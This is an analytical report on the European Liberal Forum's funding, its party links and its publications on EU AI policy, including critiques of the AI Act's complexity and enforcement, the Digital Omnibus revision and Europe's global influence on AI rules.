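# The European Liberal Forum on AI regulation and digital policy

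## What the European Liberal Forum is and how it publishes on technology

The European Liberal Forum (ELF), founded in 2007, is a think tank and political foundation in Brussels. It is attached to the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe Party (ALDE Party), a federation of national liberal parties. Since 2020 it has held events on artificial intelligence and published edited volumes and papers about it. Academics from outside the forum, member foundations and liberal politicians write most of these publications. Much of their work concerns the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and Europe's ability to build and use its own AI.

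### A foundation tied to a party

Under Regulation 2025/2445 (European Union, 2025), a European political foundation must be formally affiliated with a European political party, and its activities must support and complement that party's objectives. It must do at least one of four things: contribute to debate on European policy, run seminars, training and studies, cooperate with others to promote democracy, or give national foundations and academics a framework for working together.

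The law separates parties and foundations financially. A foundation may not fund parties, candidates, other foundations or referendum campaigns, but it may run joint activities with its own member organisations. In *European political parties and foundations*, a resolution of 16 June 2026, the European Parliament says that foundations should serve everyone on equal terms, not only the members or voters of one party.

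The Authority for European Political Parties and European Political Foundations, an independent EU body, registers these organisations, checks that they follow the rules and can impose sanctions. According to its *European Liberal Forum* register entry, the Authority notified ELF of its registration in July 2017. In 2024 it gave parties and foundations the chance to put things right in eight cases, which involved prohibited donations and the funding of other entities through joint activities. It also adopted one sanction decision that year. The European Parliament (2026) gives these figures in its review of its own 2024 budget but does not name the organisations. Under the 2025 regulation, the Authority must punish breaches of the donation rules without first offering a chance to correct them.

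### Who pays for it

The European Parliament paid ELF €2,722,333 for 2024, the latest final figure. The grant covered 89% of ELF's eligible costs, below the 95% limit. Only the foundations of the centre-right European People's Party and the Party of European Socialists received more. Parliament divides part of its funding for foundations equally among recipients and the rest according to how many MEPs each foundation's affiliated party has.

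The accounts in the European Liberal Forum's *ELF Annual Report 2024* (2025) show the same grant and break down the rest.

| Income in 2024 | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament grant | €2,722,333 | 87.8% |
| Donations | €122,000 | 3.9% |
| Regular member contributions | €38,375 | 1.2% |
| Other own resources | €218,388 | 7.0% |

"Other own resources" are mostly extra payments from member organisations and contributions to shared projects.

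The donors include Apple, AT&T, Google, InterDigital, Microsoft and Vodafone, which all have a direct interest in digital regulation. The drug maker Janssen, 3M, a fuel manufacturers' association and some of ELF's own members also gave. Apple's distribution company appears on the list twice, and Google appears through both an Irish and a Belgian subsidiary. The list has no amounts, but the law caps donations at €18,000 per donor per year. ELF does not take money from private entities based outside the EU, but it can accept donations from the European subsidiaries of American companies. Readers have to look to the Authority for individual sums. Under the disclosure rules on ELF's *Support Our Mission!* page, the name of anyone who gives more than €3,000 becomes public whether or not the donor agrees.

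On a web page for businesses, *Are you company or business stakeholder, interested in supporting independent research?*, ELF promises companies that support its work no influence over the results, and describes its research as "fully independent and unbiased". ELF's accounts give this some support, since corporate donors provide only about 4% of its income. But the accounts can't settle the question, because a company may value access to policymakers more than influence over research. In 2024 ELF held a series of dialogues that brought industry together with MEPs and civil society.

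MEPs seem ambivalent about private money. In its June 2026 resolution, the European Parliament argues that foundations need stable funding to prevent "undue private influence", and asks the Commission to propose letting EU grants cover 100% of eligible costs. But it also asks for a higher cap on donations.

### Party, group and foundation

ELF publishes, runs training and holds events. It is easy to confuse with two other organisations, the ALDE Party and Renew Europe. The ALDE Party brings national parties together and adopts a common manifesto for European elections. Renew Europe is the European Parliament group where MEPs from ALDE member parties sit with other centrists and vote on laws.

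Some people have roles in more than one of ELF, the ALDE Party and Renew Europe. Svenja Hahn, president of the ALDE Party and a Renew Europe MEP, wrote the foreword to ELF's 2025 study on AI. Jan-Christoph Oetjen, an MEP, became ELF's president in September 2024. Three other members of the nine-person board elected that autumn, Lucia Yar, Jeannette Baljeu and Brigitte van den Berg, are also MEPs. The 2024 annual report lists Francesco Cappelletti, a former ELF staff member and an editor of the 2025 study, as an associate fellow and as adviser to the MEP João Cotrim Figueiredo. In the same report, ELF's executive director, Alva Finn, writes that ELF's ideas helped shape the party's manifesto and that its engagement with Renew Europe is "stronger than ever". These ties don't make ELF's papers party policy, but they do make it easier for the papers to reach the party and its MEPs.

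### The members and how they publish together

The European Liberal Forum counted 56 member organisations in 33 countries for 2024. Some are the foundations or international offices of national parties, some are independent think tanks, and one is the youth organisation European Liberal Youth (LYMEC). Members include Zavod 14 in Ljubljana, NEOS Lab in Vienna, which works alongside the Austrian party NEOS, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation in Potsdam, which works alongside Germany's Free Democrats.

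ELF has a tiny research staff and depends on other people to write its publications. At the end of 2024, its policy and research unit consisted of one manager, Maartje Schulz. Its accounts list €56,950 for studies and research and €997,099 for seminars and exhibitions, although the second figure may well include the cost of publications that came out of projects, since the accounts list zero for publication costs.

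A joint publication usually starts from an event. The Liberal Hack, a policy competition in Vienna from 28 to 30 October 2022, is a well-documented case. ELF organised it with support from LYMEC and NEOS Lab, and each of the three supplied one member of the jury. Four teams of young liberals worked on AI, augmented reality, blockchain and connected devices. The European Liberal Forum then published their proposals as a booklet in cooperation with LYMEC, with co-funding from the European Parliament. The AI team, with members from Cyprus, Lithuania and Romania, wanted an optional software update for every computer and phone that would show what percentage of an article was false. They put the cost at €250 million. How the software would know what was true, which is the hard part, got one sentence. (The augmented reality team won.)

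ELF and the Naumann Foundation held a two-day conference in Brussels in April 2024, and the proposals from it went into *Renewing Europe*, a handbook for new and returning MEPs. Zavod 14 can join projects under the same legal rule as larger partners such as the Naumann Foundation, which lets ELF share an activity with a member but not simply pass on its grant.

### Formats and main titles on AI

ELF's online catalogue has 29 pages of about a dozen entries each, and AI accounts for a small part of it. Studies are book-length, usually with several authors and one or more editors. Policy papers are shorter and argue for particular measures. Each issue of the Future Europe Journal has one theme, such as defence in 2024. Techno-Politics is both a book series and an annual forum on technology and political power. The books listed on ELF's page for the series cover digital autonomy, 5G and 6G networks,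 cybersecurity and the use of data in parliaments. The book on parliaments is number 4 on that page, but the 2025 AI study also has number 4 on its cover, so the study is easier to find as ELF Study 10.

The titles that matter most for AI are these:

- After April 2021: *Enhancing the Commission's AI Act Proposal*, by Benjamin Jan, on the draft law.
- 2022: the Liberal Hack, whose booklet has a chapter on AI.
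- 2024: *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an edited volume on AI law and international cooperation.
- 2024: *Digitalisation and Liberal Values*, on the limits that liberal principles set in the digital world.
- 2025: *Designing Europe's Future*, a study that calls for Europe to build AI as well as regulate it.
- 2026: *Society 6.0*, a policy paper on how AI and automation should serve people.

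The 2026 Techno-Politics Forum focused on space, under the title "Europe's Race to Space". The programme still included AI, with "AI in orbit" and a discussion of regulation beyond the AI Act. Issue 8 of the journal, which the European Liberal Forum lists among its 2026 publications, also focused on space.

### Whose views these are

*Designing Europe's Future* (Cappelletti, Schulz and Borgne, 2025) carries a disclaimer in its front matter that ELF uses in much the same form elsewhere: "The views expressed herein are those of the authors alone." The disclaimer adds that these views do not necessarily reflect those of the European Parliament or of ELF. A chapter that calls the AI Act too complicated is therefore evidence of what its author thinks and of what ELF considered worth publishing, but it is not an ELF position on the Act.

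The disclaimer is only a partial guide to reading these publications, because ELF chooses the subject, editors and contributors, and the people who introduce a volume often hold office. In her introduction to the 2025 study, Schulz writes that "we aim to articulate an optimistic, liberal vision for AI", which is about as close as the book comes to an institutional position. Hahn takes a similar line in the foreword, asking for less red tape and easier access to capital. When several authors make the same complaint in different years, it is fair to call it a tendency in ELF's publications, though each argument should still be credited to its author.

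The study includes "Building Europe's AI Capacity: A Partnership Made in Brittany", by Philippe Guillotel, who works for InterDigital, a company that develops and licenses wireless and video technology. Cappelletti and colleagues label it an "industry note" in the table of contents, which sets it apart from the academic chapters. InterDigital's French research arm also donated to ELF in 2024. There is no sign that the donation bought the space, and the cap keeps the sum small, but readers who see only the label will not learn about the donation.

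### The AI Act in outline

Almost everything ELF publishes about regulation assumes some knowledge of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems apply later.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. If a company had built and marketed the Liberal Hack's fake-news detector, that company would have been the provider, and a newspaper using the detector to screen articles would have been a deployer. A person using it at home to check the news would have been neither.

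The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a short list outright, including:

- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- manipulative techniques that cause significant harm
- the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances, such as the search for a missing person.

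High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. A system can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act, in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and the courts. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. Providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance.

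Transparency duties apply to some systems whatever their risk class. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

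The law sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

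The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rest, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. If a bank uses a system built on another company's general-purpose model to decide who gets a loan, the model's provider answers to the Commission and the bank answers to a national authority. A European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, tries to keep the national authorities consistent. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for most other breaches can reach €15 million or 3%.

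## Is the AI Act too complex, or too weakly enforced?

Two ELF authors criticise the AI Act for nearly opposite reasons. Gian Marco Bovenzi argues that companies can't work out which of its duties apply to them, while Fabio Telarico argues that authorities in poorer countries are too weak to enforce it. Liberal MEPs played a large part in writing the Act.

### The liberals who helped write it

Renew Europe published a position paper on AI in February 2020, just before the Commission's White Paper. The group's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the position paper as the first comprehensive view from any political group in the Parliament. In an op-ed on the ALDE Party's website, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, four Renew MEPs (Ansip, Beer and colleagues, 2020) asked for common European standards and for binding law "on a risk-based approach, where needed". They wanted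 companies to anticipate the misuse of their own systems, and the public to be able to see how algorithms learn and function. They also wanted more investment and a freer flow of non-personal data.

ELF had taken up the subject a little earlier, in *How to Regulate AI?*, a policy paper that Košmerlj, Bratko and colleagues (2019) wrote for it and that came out in November 2019. The better-known *Liberal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence in Europe and Beyond* followed in 2021, but ELF lists it as "Renew Europe Position Paper 2", one of four that it published for the group that year. In that case the ideas came from the MEPs, and the foundation published them. There is no public evidence that an ELF paper changed the text of the Act.

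Two Renew MEPs worked directly on the text of the Act. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian who had co-written the 2020 op-ed, led Parliament's work on it with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei. Svenja Hahn was a shadow rapporteur, which meant she negotiated the bill on behalf of her political group.

The final Act contains much of what the op-ed asked for, including one set of rules for the whole EU and heavier duties for riskier uses. Its list of banned practices goes further than the op-ed, which didn't call for any bans and said only that live facial recognition needed careful assessment. Parliament and the Council also added a chapter on general-purpose models, which wasn't in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The liberals got less on openness, since providers of high-risk systems must document how those systems work, but mostly for authorities and customers rather than the public. Parliament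 also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places but had to accept exceptions for the police. Renew can't claim all the credit for what the liberals did get, because the op-ed welcomes the Commission's earlier promise to legislate.

In Renew Europe's *Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), the group's president, Dacian Cioloș, welcomed the Commission's proposal and hoped it would set a trend, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had done. A year later, Renew Europe (2022) still took credit for pushing for an EU-wide framework. By 2025 the tone was more critical. Hahn helped negotiate the AI Act, though she doesn't mention this in her foreword to the study edited by Cappelletti and colleagues. She complains there that debates about AI have been "dominated by fear and regulation" and that Europe risks "overburdening" innovators with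 "complex compliance".

### Bovenzi's complaint

Bovenzi's chapter in the same study argues this in detail. He works on data risk at Deloitte, so he probably sees more of the companies that struggle with the law than of those that don't. He counts 68 definitions in the Act, 517 uses of "provider" or "providers" and 228 of "obligation" or "obligations". A company may be a provider, a deployer, an importer, a distributor or an authorised representative, and all of these are also "operators", a term he calls redundant.

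The AI Act's definitions are in Article 3, which he cites correctly in one footnote, but elsewhere he places them in Article 4. That article concerns AI literacy, meaning what staff know about the systems they use. He may have confused the Act with the GDPR, whose definitions are in Article 4. His references to provisions such as "Article 4(63)" need the same correction, though his descriptions of the terms are mostly sound.

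The definition of an AI system went through several drafts. In a chapter of the volume edited by Aristovnik, Ravšelj and Tomaževič (2024), *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Đorđe Krivokapić, Andrea Nikolić and Ivona Živković show how lawmakers replaced a list of techniques with a general test of whether a system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, with some autonomy. They think this test excludes a spreadsheet with fixed formulas, which seems right. They also think it excludes the statistics package SPSS, which is less obvious because SPSS can fit predictive models to data.

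Bovenzi also objects to the pyramid of unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, because the Act's articles never set it out. This is a fair point about the wording, but it matters little in practice, since the pyramid matches the Act's separate chapters on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) uses a similar one. General-purpose models are a harder problem because they don't fit on the pyramid. A model can carry "systemic risk" under one set of rules while a product built on it is "high-risk" under another, and Bovenzi is right that lawyers and engineers have to work this out together.

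### A company fine-tunes a licensed model

Bovenzi's main example is a company that licenses an AI tool from a third-party platform, runs it in its own environment and fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset, to do a particular job better. Has the company developed a new AI system, which would make it a provider, or is it still a deployer using someone else's?

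Article 25 answers part of this. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It makes a "substantial modification" to such a system, and the system stays high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

None of the three cases applies if the company fine-tunes a general office assistant to answer staff questions about holiday leave. But if it fine-tunes the same assistant to rank job applicants, the third case applies, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The company then has all the duties of a high-risk provider.

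In the second case, which is harder, the tool was already sold for ranking applicants, and the company retrains it on ten years of its own hiring decisions. The change is "substantial" if the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. Bovenzi's worry is strongest here, because a customer may not know what the provider foresaw and would have to ask.

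He goes too far when he writes that general-purpose systems "appear to fall beyond the scope" of Article 25. The article's third case expressly names them, and his own summary of that case includes them. His point about the Commission's online Compliance Checker is stronger. He reports that the tool can reclassify a company as a provider under Article 25 even when no high-risk system is involved, which conflicts with the article and gives companies good reason to be confused.

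Article 25 covers systems, but for the underlying model the company can consult the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which Bovenzi does not discuss. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A company that modifies such a model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

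Take a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24.
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19.

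The company is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. If it doesn't know how much computing the original model took, it can use a threshold of a third of 10^23 instead, and it is still about 800 times below that. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25. Even a company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own modification, not the whole model. So hardly any ordinary business will become the provider of a general-purpose model by fine-tuning one.

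Bovenzi also asks which duties apply to a company that is both provider and deployer. Both sets apply, as the Act's preamble states. It remains unclear when tuning a low-risk tool amounts to developing a new one, but this makes little practical difference because the provider of a low-risk system mainly has transparency duties. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

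### Was the GDPR clearer and lighter?

Bovenzi argues that the GDPR had more straightforward wording than the AI Act, put "far fewer burdens" on companies and was never a barrier to progress. The GDPR is shorter, with 26 definitions and 99 articles compared with the AI Act's 68 and 113. But it applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, including dentists and tennis clubs, while the AI Act's heavy duties apply to far fewer.

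It wasn't obvious who was responsible for data under the GDPR either. In 2018 the Court of Justice had to decide whether a German education company was responsible for the data that Facebook collected from visitors to the company's fan page. The Court ruled that the company and Facebook were jointly responsible. It was applying the GDPR's predecessor, but the GDPR kept that law's basic definition of who is responsible.

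The claim about progress is even weaker. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Losing some of these apps may not have harmed their users' privacy, but the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the GDPR held nobody back.

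The GDPR also restricts AI directly. In the volume edited by Aristovnik and colleagues, Sébastien Fassiaux argues that data protection and competition authorities set "arguably the most important limits" on the use of AI today, and the French data protection authority is one of his main examples. Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to stop ChatGPT in 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Some of the burden that companies experience as AI regulation may well come from the GDPR, which Bovenzi holds up as the model. His complaint that the AI Act overlaps with other rules is stronger, since a company that trains AI on personal data has to satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR.

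### Telarico's worry about Bulgaria

Telarico's chapter, also in the 2024 volume, begins with the authorities that must enforce the Act. Each country has to pay for its own market surveillance authority and staff it with people who understand AI, data protection and cybersecurity. He argues that poorer countries can't afford a new body, so they will give the job to an existing, already overworked regulator, which large technology companies will then find easy to influence.

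Economists call this regulatory capture. Telarico takes the idea from George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires the agency that regulates it. An inspector who deals with the same companies every week comes to depend on them for information, and the public soon loses interest in what the agency does. Political appointments make this worse, because a minister who fears losing an investor can pressure the head of the agency.

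His evidence from Bulgaria is mostly about tobacco. He cites reports by Bulgarian campaigners and researchers on the industry's influence over the economy and finance ministries and the customs agency. He also accuses the broadcasting regulator of ignoring pro-tobacco messages in outlets with sponsorship deals. Separately, he cites a leaked recording in which leaders of We Continue the Change discuss who will run supposedly independent bodies. That party had recently joined Renew Europe, so the chapter criticises ELF's own side.

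This evidence shows that Bulgarian regulators have been open to pressure, but not how they will deal with AI companies. Telarico was writing before any authority had begun to enforce the Act. The Act's design limits the harm a lenient Bulgarian authority could do. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, so the largest AI developers can't escape those rules by winning over Bulgarian officials. Each national authority can act against dangerous systems sold in its own country, so leniency in Bulgaria would not stop a German authority from acting. Bulgarians would be the most exposed, for example if a faulty system rejected them for a loan or a job.

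Telarico wants to abolish the European AI Board because, he says, it is made up of "industry representative[s]" and politically appointed lobbyists. In fact, the Board consists of representatives of the member states, and companies sit on a separate advisory forum with academics and civil society. His main argument for abolishing the Board therefore fails, though he may still be right that too many bodies share the job of coordination.

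Some of his other proposals don't depend on that mistake. He wants an EU fund to train national regulators, rewards for whistleblowers, and an AI Office independent of the Commission, modelled on the European Medicines Agency. He also points to loopholes. For example, a company that has applied to test a high-risk system in real conditions can go ahead if the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, unless national law rules out such silent approval. An understaffed authority would approve many tests this way.

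Telarico admires the American and British approach, in which existing agencies coordinate from the centre. The American part of that comparison is now out of date because it relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### What the Act costs, and for whom

Bovenzi says that working out the Act takes companies "an enormous amount of time (and money)" but gives no figures. When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The Commission also estimated that companies using such systems would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

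Those averages hide a large fixed cost. A study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the one the Act requires, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A medical device maker that already has such a system would avoid most of that cost. By the same estimate, a start-up whose only product cost €170,000 to build would spend more on setting up the system than on building the product.

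The usual reply is that the Act imposes few or no duties on most uses of AI. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tested this estimate by classifying 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%.

That result supports both sides. Far fewer than half of the systems were clearly high-risk, so the heaviest costs fall on a minority. But specialists couldn't classify two systems in five, which supports Bovenzi's point about clarity. The final Act is somewhat less strict than the draft the specialists used, because it exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, although deciding which systems qualify also takes legal work.

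All the cost figures are forecasts, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply and nobody has been able to measure what full compliance costs. So far, companies have mainly spent money on working out their obligations and preparing to meet them.

The two complaints also partly overlap. A vague definition adds to a company's legal fees and takes up staff time that a small authority doesn't have, so clearer rules would help both. Bovenzi and Telarico disagree about what to do next. Bovenzi wants to free companies from some duties, while Telarico wants authorities to have more money and power to enforce them.

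### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission proposed revising the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) in November 2025. Parliament backed its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems would have begun.

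| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) per country | August 2026 | August 2027 |

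The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies and removes overlapping rules for machinery. It makes the Act stricter in one respect, adding bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Renew Europe again had a leading part in the revision, as its Irish MEP Michael McNamara was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. Parliament insisted on fixed dates so that companies could plan. The revision fits the foreword, in which Hahn welcomes the EU's "recent shift towards promoting AI development" and calls for action to follow. In 2020, by contrast, Renew Europe was asking for new EU rules so that member states would not each pass their own.

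The changes to the Act so far have done most to meet Hahn's demand for less red tape, especially for smaller companies. They have done little to meet Bovenzi's, because the main changes leave the line between provider and deployer where it was. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels has mainly gained time.

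The extra time will help only if the technical standards arrive. These translate the Act's general requirements into concrete steps, and a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August. European Parliament Research notes that the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models and points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead.

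Telarico's complaint has received the least attention. The delay gives national authorities another sixteen months to hire people before the main high-risk duties begin. Slow progress in setting up national supervision was one reason for the revision. But the Omnibus does not create the training fund he asked for, and since 2 December 2026 the same authorities have also had to enforce the new bans.

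## Should Europe lead by making rules or by building AI?

Bovenzi and Telarico disagree about how Europe should write and enforce its rules. Other ELF authors ask whether Europe puts too much effort into rules and too little into building its own AI. ELF's partners were already discussing this question before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it became the main theme of the 2025 study.

### What the partners wanted in 2020 and 2021

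In January 2020 the Institute for Politics and Society, a Prague think tank, argued in the European Liberal Forum's *AI.EU* that Europe couldn't compete in every area of AI because it had neither Silicon Valley's concentration of companies nor China's scale. It wanted public money for basic research and regional hubs with their own specialities, such as mobility, cybersecurity or industrial robotics. To attract researchers from outside the EU, it suggested fixed-term grants that weren't tied to a specific project, in the style of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

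The institute was less consistent about regulation. It asked for a "light-touch approach" and warned in a footnote that a legally binding definition of AI would threaten scientific freedom. But it also wanted "strict lines" against misuse and argued that ethics without law is not enough. A law can hardly ban uses of AI without defining AI. The AI Act does define it but exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so what the institute feared has mostly not happened.

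Prem (2021), in *#A Creative European Approach to Digital Intelligence*, a paper for NEOS Lab, objects to the "deficit narrative", in which Europe is always behind and must also remove AI's dangers before anyone sells a product. His reasons are partly technical. A programmer writing ordinary software specifies each step in advance, but a developer who trains a model finds out how it behaves only by testing it. Training on the same data in a different order may produce a different model, and one may work while the other fails. Prem concludes that developers need room to fail and that strict rules should apply to products on the market, not to research.

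He would build on Europe's existing strengths in embedded systems (the computers inside cars, heating systems and factory machines), healthcare, education and culture. Embedded systems suit his argument best because they mostly process data about machines. Healthcare and education suit it less well because AI there often handles sensitive personal data, and the Act treats many such systems as high-risk.

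### From autonomy to sovereignty

By 2022 ELF was calling the goal "digital strategic autonomy", which *Decoding EU Digital Strategic Autonomy* (Pogorel, Nestoras and Cappelletti, 2022) describes as neither protectionist nor isolationist. EU governments now prefer "digital sovereignty", which they define in a 2025 declaration as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions while still working with partners (quoted by the Commission's research service, JRC, 2026). Europe can therefore keep importing technology as long as it has a real choice. That choice costs money, because a ministry that runs on one American cloud service is free to leave only if another supplier has the capacity to take over.

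Some ELF contributors wanted the state to take a larger part in building AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for human-centric society*, which ELF published with Zavod 14 in 2023, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino compares two uses of publicly held education data. Governments could share it with researchers and companies, or public authorities could direct the development of an AI model for education. He prefers the public model. In the same volume, Telarico proposes semiconductor research, training and state-sponsored investment to support AI in Bulgaria, and Hodžić's *Towards emerging technologies and e-government* (2023) examines AI and blockchain in Croatia's public administration.

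### The Brussels Effect and three doubts about it

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to shape rules abroad through the size of its market. A company that wants European customers must follow EU rules, and following them everywhere is often cheaper than running two versions of a product. Foreign governments may also copy the law, and both effects occurred with the GDPR.

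Three authors in the study edited by Cappelletti and colleagues doubt that the AI Act will have the same success:

- Antonios Nestoras, a senior fellow at ELF, writes that "rules are downstream of capabilities". Europe's influence then depends on the consent of whoever controls the chips, models and data.
- Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher and former Hong Kong legislator, thinks the effect is too passive. Europe waits for companies to comply, while the US and China use subsidies and export controls. Many countries also want models trained on their own languages.
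- Claudia del Pozo, who directs the Eon Institute, a Mexican think tank, finds that Latin American lawmakers borrow from the Act but that their governments often can't enforce what they borrow.

The GDPR is a problem for Nestoras's argument. Europe owned few of the big platforms that the GDPR regulated, yet he says the law gave Europe influence out of proportion to its share of innovation. He needs to explain why AI is different. One possible explanation is that a company can fairly easily switch off an AI feature for European users or launch a model elsewhere first. If running two versions is cheap, the company has less reason to apply European rules worldwide.

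### What Latin America took from the AI Act

Del Pozo looks at the five countries that rank highest in the region for government readiness to use AI.

| Country | Situation in mid-2025 | Link to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate had passed a general AI bill; lower house had not voted | Modelled on the AI Act, with banned and high-risk systems |
| Chile | Bill introduced in May 2024 | Four risk levels, but principles mainly from UNESCO |
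| Colombia | More than 20 bills, no AI law | A recent government bill used the Act's risk classes |
| Uruguay | Government agency exploring a law | Endorsed a declaration on joint AI policy with the EU |
| Peru | Several general frameworks | Similar vocabulary, but duties often fall on users |

This is a kind of Brussels Effect, though del Pozo calls it "more symbolic than substantive". She cites a rule that "AI must not lie to a human being", which doesn't explain what it would mean for software to lie. She also points to weak agencies and to policies abandoned after a change of government, such as Mexico's 2018 AI strategy. But her main source for several of the region's problems is a single commentary on Peru. Brazil, which has had a data protection law similar to the GDPR since 2018, may be better prepared than Peru to enforce an AI law.

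Her most detailed case is Brazil's bill. In March 2024 two senators, Marcos Pontes and Laércio Oliveira, met officials and executives from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Washington. Pontes then called the bill "too strict" and "based on fear". He and Oliveira proposed 32 amendments that weakened its rules on accountability and copyright and narrowed the range of systems it covered. The Senate passed a weaker version in December 2024.

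Del Pozo sees this as a sign of growing pressure to follow the Trump administration's deregulation, but the dates don't support this. Joe Biden was president during both the visit and the vote, and his executive order on AI safety was still in force. Trump had won the election by the time of the December vote, so some senators may have been thinking ahead, but the trip took place eight months before he won. Lobbying by American companies explains the amendments better. Even so, the bill kept its European structure of risk classes.

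### Mok's plan for standards and diplomacy

Mok starts from the AI plans that the United States and China published three days apart in July 2025. The American plan aims to win the race with China and export American AI to allies. China's plan offers cooperation and proposes that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lead on AI standards. Mok thinks Europe could appeal to countries that trust neither power.

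He wants Europe to keep human rights and the rule of law at the centre of its approach and to keep its market open to foreign developers. He also wants it to put more effort into international standards and to defend the "multi-stakeholder" model, in which engineers, companies, academics and civil society help governments set technical rules.

His chapter contradicts itself about the ITU. He warns that China wants to give it more power, but later urges Europe to stop authoritarian states from taking power away from it. The warning fits the rest of his argument, so the later passage is probably a slip. A bigger problem is that Europe is already late with the standards for its own AI Act, so leading the world on AI standards looks ambitious.

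Of these authors, only Nestoras argues at length for building AI. Mok mainly wants better standards and diplomacy, and del Pozo wants Latin America to adapt the Act to its own conditions. In her introduction, Schulz overstates their agreement by presenting the chapters as a case for moving from the Brussels Effect to what Nestoras calls the "Brussels Innovation Effect".

### Nestoras's alternative

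By the Brussels Innovation Effect, Nestoras means that Europe should export working AI systems and institutions as well as rules, and that others should adopt them because they work. He thinks sovereignty now depends on computing power, data and talent. He proposes four kinds of shared infrastructure:

- a "compute commons", a network of supercomputers and data centres that would give computing credits to small companies, universities and public agencies
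- civic data trusts, which would hold high-quality data in areas such as health and energy under democratic control
- "open model gardens", or collections of audited models that others could build on
- test environments where developers could check a system against EU rules

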